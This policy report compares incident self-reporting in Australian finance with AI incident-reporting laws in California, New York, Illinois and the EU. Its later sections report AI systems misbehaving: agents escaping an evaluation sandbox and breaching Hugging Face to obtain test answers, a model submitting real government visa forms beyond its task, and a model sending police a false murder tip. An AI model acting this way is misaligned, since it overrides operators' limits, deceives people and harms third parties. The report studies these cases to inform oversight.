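# Self-reporting of AI safety incidents and the quality of root-cause data

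## How firms report their own failures

A self-reporting regime requires a firm to tell a regulator, or a body that monitors an industry code, about its own failures. Such regimes are common in industries where a company's mistakes can hurt people outside it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine such industries in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams. Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to face similar duties in places including California and the European Union.

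The argument for self-reporting is that the firm usually finds out about a failure first, since no regulator can watch every loan application or software update. The drawback is that what the regulator learns depends on whether people inside the firm noticed the failure, whether they decided it counted, what cause they settled on and how they described it. The data therefore reflect both the failures and the firm's habits of recording them, and much of the difficulty in using the data is telling the two apart.

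This problem is best documented in Australian financial services. Regulators and code monitors collect firms' own explanations of what caused their failures on a large scale, publish totals, and have commented, sometimes sharply, on the quality of those explanations.

### Register, report and statement

Australian law does not expressly require financial firms to keep a breach register, an internal log of their failures to meet their obligations. But the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses and regulates these firms, tells them they will need one in practice in *Breach reporting by AFS licensees and credit licensees* (2023), the main guide to the rules. One reason is that whether a breach is serious enough to report can depend on how many similar breaches came before it, and a firm without a log cannot count them.

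A firm files an event report with the regulator about a single failure, or a group of closely related failures, that meets a legal threshold. Such failures are called reportable events. The firm has a deadline and often files before it has finished investigating.

A compliance statement typically covers six or twelve months. In it, the firm states how many breaches it found, which obligations they concerned, what caused them, whom they harmed and what it did about them. Failures too small to report individually can show up here as a pattern. Both the event report and the statement draw on the register, so a failure that nobody logged will normally be missing from both.

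### ASIC's reportable situations regime

The larger of the two Australian schemes is statutory. Since 1 October 2021, every holder of an Australian financial services or credit licence has had to report what the law calls "reportable situations". Financial services licensees already had a duty to report breaches, but in 2019 a royal commission into the industry found that large firms had repeatedly failed to make required reports. Parliament then tightened the duty and extended it to lenders.

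Most reportable situations are significant breaches of "core obligations", a long list of statutory duties that starts with providing services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Firms must also report breaches they can no longer avoid, internal investigations that exceed a set time, gross negligence and serious fraud. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, subject to a cap, and in most cases also commits a crime.

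The firm files through an online portal and chooses most of its answers from lists. It gives the date of the breach and the date it first had grounds to believe one had occurred, the law involved, how the breach was discovered, how many customers it affected and what they lost. It also states whether something similar has happened before. In the root-cause field, it should tick all that apply from sixteen named categories, such as "system deficiency" or "failed change initiative", plus "other". Further questions cover rectification (fixing the underlying cause), remediation (putting right the harm to customers) and prevention. ASIC asks for no attachments and little free text, mainly a description of the event, where the firm can explain in its own words why it happened.

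ASIC's staff read the reports for signs of trouble at a firm or across the industry. They do not act on every report, and a firm may hear nothing after the automatic confirmation. Several reports over time can prompt action when a single one would not. ASIC also has to publish figures every year so that firms can see where others are failing. The same report can therefore lead to enforcement and help other firms learn. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both purposes, because accountability and learning tend to require opposite designs.

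The latest edition of ASIC's public *Reportable situations data dashboard* (2026) covers two years of reports, including 11,838 from the year to June 2026. Readers can sort the totals by product, type of problem and root cause, but they cannot see which firm reported what. ASIC warns that it has not verified the entries.

### The banks' compliance statement

Banks answer to a second body, the Banking Code Compliance Committee (BCCC). This independent monitor checks whether banks keep the promises in the Australian Banking Association's *Banking Code of Practice* (2024), some of which go beyond the law, for instance on the care of vulnerable customers. The current version of the code took effect on 28 February 2025. Banks with a retail presence in Australia must sign it to be members of the association. The scheme is small, as the association's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts total membership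 at 20 banks.

The arrangement has included six-monthly breach data since the Australian Banking Association's *BCCC Charter* (2019). Under the industry's draft of a new charter, which ASIC released for comment as *Proposed BCCC Charter* (2023), banks would report every breach of certain listed paragraphs of the code, and breaches of the rest only above a materiality threshold. The association would develop that threshold and agree it with the BCCC, so the banks would help decide which of their own breaches had to be reported. Each bank would receive an assessment of its record against its peers, and the BCCC would write a report on each round of data. The BCCC's sanctions would be limited to measures such as formal warnings, compulsory staff training, public naming and referral to ASIC.

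Banks reported in more detail and against clearer thresholds in the first statement under the 2025 code, which covered March to June 2025, according to the Banking Code Compliance Committee's *Enhanced breach reporting strengthens Code oversight*. The Adviser's *Lending emerges as leading source of Banking Code breaches* summarises the published results for the following half-year, which break down 9,326 breaches by code paragraph and also give customer numbers, financial impact and the committee's view of the causes.

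In an earlier statement, for 2017–18, the BCCC's predecessor managed the volume of breaches by asking each bank for its total number but for details of only some. It asked for details of any breach that was significant, systemic or serious, that affected more than one customer, that cost a customer more than A$1,000, or that shared its nature, cause and outcome with another. It also asked for details of a random 5 per cent of the remainder, to catch what those criteria missed. The Banking Code Compliance Monitoring Committee's *Compliance with the Code of Banking Practice 2017–18* (2018) reports 10,123 breaches, with details for 7,477. Each bank received a private report comparing it with the industry and had a meeting to discuss it. In the published charts, "Bank A" might be a different bank each time, so readers could not follow one bank through the document.

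### One failure, from the fault to the dashboard

ASIC's guide includes an example of an insurer whose system error may have kept customers from receiving their renewal documents. Someone in a business division notices and logs the incident. A risk team within the business makes initial inquiries into what went wrong, when it started, and how many customers were affected. It hands the matter to a separate compliance team, which starts to check it against the law and relevant codes and then brings in lawyers. By the time the lawyers conclude that the insurer has breached section 58 of the Insurance Contracts Act, four groups have handled the failure, and ASIC may not yet have heard of it.

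Information can go missing before the first of those groups is involved. What a firm detects depends heavily on where it looks. In the Banking Code Compliance Monitoring Committee's figures, quality checks within the business found 1.6 per cent of breaches at one bank and 77 per cent at another, and the share found through customer complaints ran from 0.3 to 70 per cent. A bank that relies on complaints will tend to miss the failures its customers cannot see. Firms also took more than a year to notice the problem and start investigating in 23 per cent of the cases in ASIC's *Insights from the reportable situations regime* (2024), which covers the year to June 2024. A rule change had pushed that share up by removing many small breaches that firms find quickly. After a year, the staff involved may have left and the software may have changed, which makes the cause harder to establish.

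The first log entry for an incident usually describes the symptom, such as documents not arriving. Later investigators start from that description.

The insurer then decides whether the breach was significant enough to report. If it decides the breach was not, the entry stays in the register and ASIC never sees it. Near misses, events that could have led to a reportable failure but did not, mostly stay there too. Since June 2025 ASIC has also exempted certain breaches that a firm fixes within 60 days, provided they affect no more than ten consumers and cost them no more than A$1,000 in total. The exemption reduces paperwork, but a fault that repeatedly causes small breaches may never be reported to the regulator.

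An insurer has 30 days to report a significant breach. The period starts when the insurer first knows of reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable event has occurred, or is reckless about whether such grounds exist. An ordinary employee's knowledge can be enough. ASIC describes a firm that put each case to a breach committee, then to an email vote, then to the chief executive, although the period had started when the compliance staff first knew. A long investigation is itself reportable, even without a finding. The 2023 guide set the limit for investigations at 30 days, and Money Management's *Reliefs introduced to help licensees with reportable situations* reports that ASIC has since extended it to 60.

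The investigation should establish the cause, but the reporting form can reduce a detailed account to a few ticked boxes. In another of ASIC's cases, a firm's progress report attributed the overcharging of customers to weak error checks, multiple manual processes and hand-offs, old packages kept on for existing customers, complicated product design, and staff oversight and error. The root-cause field has categories for controls, processes and staff but none for a product that is too complicated to administer, so that explanation is recorded only if somebody writes it in the free-text box.

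A firm may group several reportable events in one report if they involve similar conduct and share a root cause. In the guide's example, a bank finds 17 loan files in which staff failed to verify a customer's debts. It can file one report for all 17 because it has concluded that these were isolated human errors and that training and procedures were sound. If it had traced some to poor training and others to an unclear policy, it would have needed more than one report. The number of reports therefore depends on the firm's diagnosis, which may have been hurried.

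The insurer should then send updates: after six months if it has sent none, when its understanding changes (a different root cause, say), and when it finishes investigating, fixing and compensating. ASIC's *How to submit a reportable situation* says that the portal keeps the report and its updates in one folder and fills in each new update with the earlier answers. An unchanged root cause in the final update may therefore be a confirmed finding or just an answer that nobody revisited.

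ASIC keeps earlier versions of firms' reports, but the public does not see them. Its dashboard counts each report once, under the original date, with the contents of the latest update. If a firm first reports two affected customers and later reports 150, the dashboard shows 150. The update makes the figure more accurate, but outsiders cannot see how wrong the first estimate was or how often firms revise the cause they reported.

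Before publishing the reports, ASIC removes all free text to protect personal and sensitive information, so readers would not see the overcharging firm's remark about product design even if it had reached this stage. ASIC also leaves out investigations that found no significant breach, reports that firms lodged with the prudential regulator instead, and reports that readers could have viewed individually. The last group made up only 136 of the 12,001 reports from 2024–25, but the breaches in them affected 5.4 million customers. ASIC gave summary figures for this group separately.

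### Five tests of the data

Losses of this kind damage the data in different ways, and five tests help to separate them.

- *Completeness* is whether the data include every event that belongs in them. Five banks reported not one breach of their lending obligations for the whole of 2017–18, which the Banking Code Compliance Monitoring Committee thought unlikely to be accurate.
- *Validity* is whether an entry captures what its label promises. The BCCC concluded from the data for late 2025, as The Adviser reported, that "staff error" often marks where a bank found a breach and not necessarily why it happened.
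- *Reliability* is whether two people with the same facts would make the same entry. ASIC leaves the choice of root-cause categories to "professional judgement", so when a firm misses a change in the law one employee might choose "failed change initiative" and another "misunderstanding of obligation(s)".
- *Comparability* is whether a figure means the same thing from one firm, or one year, to the next. One report on ASIC's dashboard may stand for a single wrong answer to a customer and another for thousands of overcharged accounts.
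- *Timeliness* is whether the data arrive while they can still be of use. A report that reached ASIC in July 2025 first appeared on the public dashboard on 19 October 2026.

Meeting one test can make a regime fail another. A 30-day deadline informs the regulator quickly but makes firms name causes and estimate losses before they know them. ASIC's relief for small breaches should make the set of reports easier to read, but also somewhat less complete and harder to compare with earlier years.

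### How far the comparison with AI carries

Employees at AI developers and banks are in much the same position when they must pick a cause from a list, under a deadline, in a report to someone who can punish their employer. Other parts of the Australian experience apply less well to AI developers.

Australia has about 6,500 financial services licensees and more than 4,000 credit licensees, judging by the percentages ASIC publishes. Their duties are mostly long settled. For example, a section of an Act requires insurers to send renewal documents, and a competent lawyer can tell whether an insurer has breached it. The causes of breaches are also familiar, so an investigator who suspects a keying error or a fault in an interest calculation knows where to look. For AI, Wei and Heim noted that as of July 2025 there was no consensus even on what an "incident" is. They also expect knowledge of AI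 harms to be spread among many parties, as it is with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison control centres each know part of what happened. If they are right, the developer will often not be the first to find out, and the usual argument for self-reporting is somewhat weaker.

Only a handful of AI developers now face these duties, so the group is closer in size to the banks' scheme than to ASIC's, and one firm's reports can determine the overall trend. Reported breaches of the banking code fell by 9.5 per cent in 2017–18, even though most banks reported more than the year before. The Banking Code Compliance Monitoring Committee traced the fall to one of the four largest banks, whose count had dropped from 8,064 to 5,848, and was not convinced that the lower total meant better compliance.

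## What AI developers are asked to report

California asks AI developers to report much less than ASIC asks of banks and other lenders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The duty applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Reportable incidents are serious, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

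New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same four points. Its reporting rules, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union has two sets of rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice, in which they promise to send the authorities a root-cause analysis and a final report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

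| | California | New York | EU code of practice | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions |
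| Date | One date | One date | Timeline | No list of fields in the article |
| Description | Short statement, plus why the incident qualifies | Same as California | Chain of events | No list of fields in the article |
| Harm | No separate field | No separate field | Harm caused and parties affected | Risk assessment of the incident |
| Model involved | Only whether internal use was involved | Same as California | The model's part in the incident | Investigation of the system concerned |
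| Root cause | Not required | Not required | Root-cause analysis | Investigation required |
| Corrective action | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Updates | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Every 4 weeks until resolution | A complete report may follow an incomplete one |
| Final report | None | None | Within 60 days of resolution | No fixed date |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from January 2028 | None required | None required |

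Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it occurred. They must report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, so a developer's first account of an incident goes to the office that could sue over it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many obligations start a year later.

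A developer could therefore have to report the same incident to New York within three days and to California within fifteen. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that large developers will face overlapping duties from the start of 2027. The overlap will produce more reports, but the two states' forms would mostly collect the same few details.

### What four answers leave out

Suppose an AI agent running warehouse equipment keeps operating after someone issues a stop command, and a worker is injured. The developer would cover all four points by telling California the date, describing the event in two sentences, classifying it as a loss of control causing bodily injury, and stating that a customer was using the model. The developer would not have to say which model was running, whether the stop command reached it, whether the customer had switched off a safeguard, or whether other customers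 have the same setup.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the form has to include only the date of the incident, not the date of discovery. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) could therefore receive a complete report and still be unable to tell whether it was late or how long the incident went unnoticed. ASIC can work out how long incidents at banks go unnoticed because it asks for both dates.

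New York has the same gap, and the start of its 72-hour reporting period is harder to determine because the period can begin before the developer has decided that an incident occurred. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they made decisions about reporting. Those records would show when the period began, but the form does not require developers to submit them.

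There are reasons to keep a first report short. Three days after an incident, a developer may know little about the cause, and the Australian experience suggests that a deadline can push firms to name one too early. Members of the public also use the form, and they probably couldn't explain why someone else's model failed. Because the rules cover only a few developers, an official could also call them to ask about the cause.

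These arguments justify a short first report better than they justify having no second one. In both states a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but does not have to. California's law sets out no procedure for follow-up questions. If OES asks them by telephone, what it learns will depend on who calls and how willing the developer is to talk, and the answers may be hard to compare with those from another incident.

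The first record of an urgent incident may contain even less information. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. Neither state specifies what that warning must contain. The developer must also report separately to OES or New York's office, under a different deadline.

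California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules. New York requires a developer that takes this route to send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it. California's law has no such requirement, and the federal rule need not require reports to California. If California's Office of Emergency Services accepted a federal rule without that requirement, it might never learn of some incidents.

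Every frontier developer in California must report incidents, but only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. New York's top penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and face no such penalty for failing to report an incident.

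California also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to submit these through the same confidential portal as incident reports. An official could compare an incident with the risks the developer had described beforehand, but the law does not require the developer to do so.

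### Staged reports in Europe

The EU code deals with the lack of early information by asking for several reports. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must keep the documents for at least five years.

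Serious disruption of critical infrastructure has the shortest reporting deadline. Signatories have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), ten days to report deaths and fifteen to report other serious harm.

The code also partly defines "root-cause analysis". A signatory should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. In the warehouse case, the developer would have to explain what instructions the agent had received and why nothing stopped it. However, the code does not include a list of causes, so two developers could describe the same failure in terms too different to be counted together.

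The timing of the final report also depends on what "resolved" means, since that is when the 60 days begin. A developer might call an incident resolved when it withdraws the model, when it blocks the prompt that caused the trouble, or when it has retrained the model and tested the result. Counting from withdrawal could produce a final report before anyone understands the failure, while waiting for retraining and testing could mean many months of updates every four weeks.

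Developers also have to track incidents that happen outside their own companies. The Future of Life Institute says signatories should monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. California lets outsiders report to the state but does not require developers to look for incidents. Tracking outside incidents matters more for AI than for a bank's home loans, because a developer may never see how another company has built its model into a product.

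Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. But the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay. A company that does not sign still has to report, but it does not have to follow the code's schedule or its list of what a report must contain.

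The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to late 2025, found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents, including escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed reports on people who misuse their models, but these mainly describe what attackers tried and how the company stopped them, so they provide little information about the company's own mistakes.

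Article 73 also requires an investigation but doesn't prescribe the report's layout. A provider must report once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, between its system and a serious incident, and no later than the outer deadline. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This restriction may be as useful as a root-cause field for software that a developer can overwrite in minutes. California's and New York's reporting rules contain no similar restriction.

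The timetable for Article 73 has been less settled than the code's. The AI Act set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### What California's first summary can contain

From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The four required answers would let OES publish how many incidents there were, when they happened, which part of the legal definition each met, and how many involved internal use. OES could also describe themes in the short statements.

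Incident reports would show how many incidents came from inadequate testing, or how many developers had fixed the fault, only if developers volunteered the information. The reports also could not reliably show whether the same model had failed twice. A legislature deciding what safety measures to require would probably find these facts more useful than the ones developers must report.

The number of incidents in the summary will also need explanation. The summary covers the reports OES has reviewed, which must include those from developers and may include those from the public. If three people report the same incident, it could be counted three times unless OES matches the reports, which is difficult if they do not name the model. A developer's first account may also be the only one on file, since amendments are optional.

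Because so few developers are covered, OES will probably have to omit some detail to keep them anonymous. If there were only two incidents in a year, an informed reader might guess the companies from a table by type and internal use. ASIC leaves reports out of its dashboard when readers could identify them individually, and OES may have to decide whether to do the same. OES must also withhold anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so it may be able to say least about the most serious incidents.

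In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the law as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. They conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The four-point form looks like a weak start by that standard, although the law only says what the form must include and does not forbid OES from adding questions. An optional field for the root cause would be easy to add, but making developers answer it might require new legislation.

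New York has more freedom than California to improve its incident report form. Its office, DIGIT, can adopt rules as needed to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028, DIGIT must also publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law the office recommends, and it can add anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety. California's Department of Technology reviews that state's law each year to consider which models and developers it should cover, but the statute does not require the department to reconsider what an incident report contains.

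An event in the summer of 2026 suggests why a fuller account would be useful. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an OpenAI security evaluation whose safeguards were too weak to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. It presumably helped that they knew what to look for, which they would not have learned from an anonymous tally of incidents.

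### Templates with more detail

Matias and Zhang argue that transparency about AI incidents will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing them. Templates exist as a starting point, but California's and New York's reporting rules do not require developers to use them.

The closest match to this report's subject is the common reporting framework for AI incidents published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It has 29 criteria, of which only a small core is mandatory. The criteria fall under eight headings: basic details of the incident, the harm, people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, task and output, and other information. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws.

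The OECD framework is good for describing the setting of an incident. A regulator could use it to find failures in hospitals or failures that harmed children. It is less suited to explaining why a system failed. An investigator who sees "Data and input" knows where to look, but a supplier, a careless employee or an attacker could have caused the fault in the data, and each would require a different remedy.

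Financial regulators have gone further in asking about causes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

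In the first notice, the firm must give the times it detected and classified the incident, describe it, list the criteria that made it major and say how the firm discovered it. The firm can leave the root cause until the final report, where it must choose from five broad categories and a longer list of narrower ones, and also explain the cause in words. In that report it must also summarise how it resolved the incident, give separate dates for when it addressed the root cause and when it resolved the incident, and state the costs and any money recovered.

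| DORA cause category | Examples of narrower categories | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actions | Deliberate acts by insiders, theft, fraud | A user who gets around a safeguard also reveals a weakness in it |
| Process failure | Unclear responsibilities, weak monitoring, poor project management | Few; an evaluation with poor safeguards would fit |
| System failure or malfunction | Hardware capacity, software configuration, ageing equipment | A model can cause harm with all its hardware and software running normally |
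| Human error | Omission, mistake, lack of skills, miscommunication | The person may work for the developer, a customer or neither |
| External event | Natural disasters, failures at third parties | One company's third party may be the developer that should be reporting |

DORA also counts incidents that are too small to report individually as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. This closes part of the gap left by ASIC's exemption for small breaches. The rule works only if the firm recognises that the causes are the same, and a firm that would rather not report has some reason to describe them differently.

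The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in 2025. FIRE is a common format for reporting operational failures, including cyberattacks, so that a firm working in several countries does not have to report the same failure in incompatible formats. It has four parts: details of the report, details of the incident, its impact, and its closure, which includes the cause and lessons. About half of its roughly 100 items are optional, which makes FIRE easier for regulators to adopt but means that two regulators using it could still collect quite different data.

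AI developers that report to several regulators have much the same problem that FIRE addresses. A shared format would let a developer fill in the state forms first and later add the fields that the EU code requires, without writing a new account of the incident each time.

### Which fields could carry over

Many of these fields would work for AI almost unchanged. A developer can give the dates when an incident began, when staff noticed it and when they decided it was reportable. The last two dates would be enough for California to check whether the developer reported on time. The developer can also say whether an employee, a customer, a journalist or an automated monitor found the problem, and list the measures it took and when.

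The harm field needs more work. DORA's forms cover clients, transactions and costs, which a bank can usually count. An AI developer can count the accounts that received a faulty model, but most of those users may have been unharmed, and people who never used the model may have been hurt. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot count users at all. For this reason, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. A form could at least have separate fields for confirmed harm and possible exposure, and let the developer answer "unknown".

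A field for the model would need more than a product name, because the developer or the customer may change the model's instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can use while the name stays the same. A useful entry would identify the versions of the model and the software around it, and who controlled each part. Otherwise, a regulator may receive two reports that name the same product but concern quite different systems.

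Corrective action raises a similar problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had rolled back a GPT-4o update that it found "overly flattering or agreeable", and that it can roll back deployed models worldwide. A rollback can stop the harm within hours without revealing what went wrong in training. DORA's separate dates for addressing the root cause and resolving the incident would suit such a case, provided the form also defined what counts as addressing the cause of a model's behaviour.

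## Which events must be reported

A developer fills in an incident form only after someone at the company decides that an event meets the definition of a reportable incident. The definitions that lawmakers and agencies have written so far differ widely on which events qualify, as three cases that became public between July and October 2026 show.

### Three cases

The largest is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents built on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this in its first statement, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded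 four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to other third parties.

OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the test could continue. By 11 July, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company disclosed it the next day.

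Anthropic's two cases are much smaller. The company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 visa applications this way in May and August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

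On 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip ended up in spam, and no investigator received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

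### Four ways to qualify as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four limbs:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
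2. A "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault,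 extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The first three categories all require actual harm. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. A loss of control that breaks one worker's finger is reportable, but one that destroys $900 million of property apparently is not if nobody is injured.

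The fourth limb does not require harm, but an event must meet all three of its conditions. The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately test whether their models will deceive them, and would otherwise have to consider reporting every test in which one did. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and only under this limb, so if a model injured someone during a test, the developer would still have to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests a broader exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

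Neither Anthropic case comes close to qualifying. Nobody got hurt, and the false tip misled the police, while the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so its training may not have used enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below that threshold.

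The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. It caused no physical injury and far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth limb could apply, and Arnold and Llerena find it uncertain whether the breach meets each of its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, or they may just have used every available means without hiding it. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. The last condition looks hardest to meet, because most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk and this breach was far from causing mass injury.

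Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that an earlier, stronger bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

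### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
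- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is wider than the American state laws in two ways. The words "directly or indirectly" cover harm that a model causes through a long chain of events, and the definition does not require 50 casualties, a billion dollars in damage or a loss of control, although it still requires harm. Developers who sign the EU code of practice must also report serious cybersecurity breaches.

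OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The notification does not show that reporting was required. The intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, which OpenAI has signed. Under the Act alone, the company could have argued that the harm to Hugging Face's property was not serious. It could also have argued that the Act's duties apply only to models on the EU market, whereas an internal research model did most of the damage. Neither Anthropic case seems to be reportable under the Act or the code, since the incidents with the visa forms and the tip harmed no one and did not involve a break-in.

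### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that takes a different approach. NIST, the federal standards institute, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit. Hoefer notes that an event counts even if it affects no one outside the developer.

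Cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, are a separate category from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both, as when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident even if every computer involved stays secure. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its main incident-response manual, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

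A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This differs from the usual meaning of a near miss. Wei and Heim, for instance, count events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. The Philadelphia tip was a near miss by that standard, because it ended up in spam. Under the federal guidance, if sending the tip was a significant action outside the limits of the task, it was a control incident as soon as the model pressed "submit", regardless of the spam filter.

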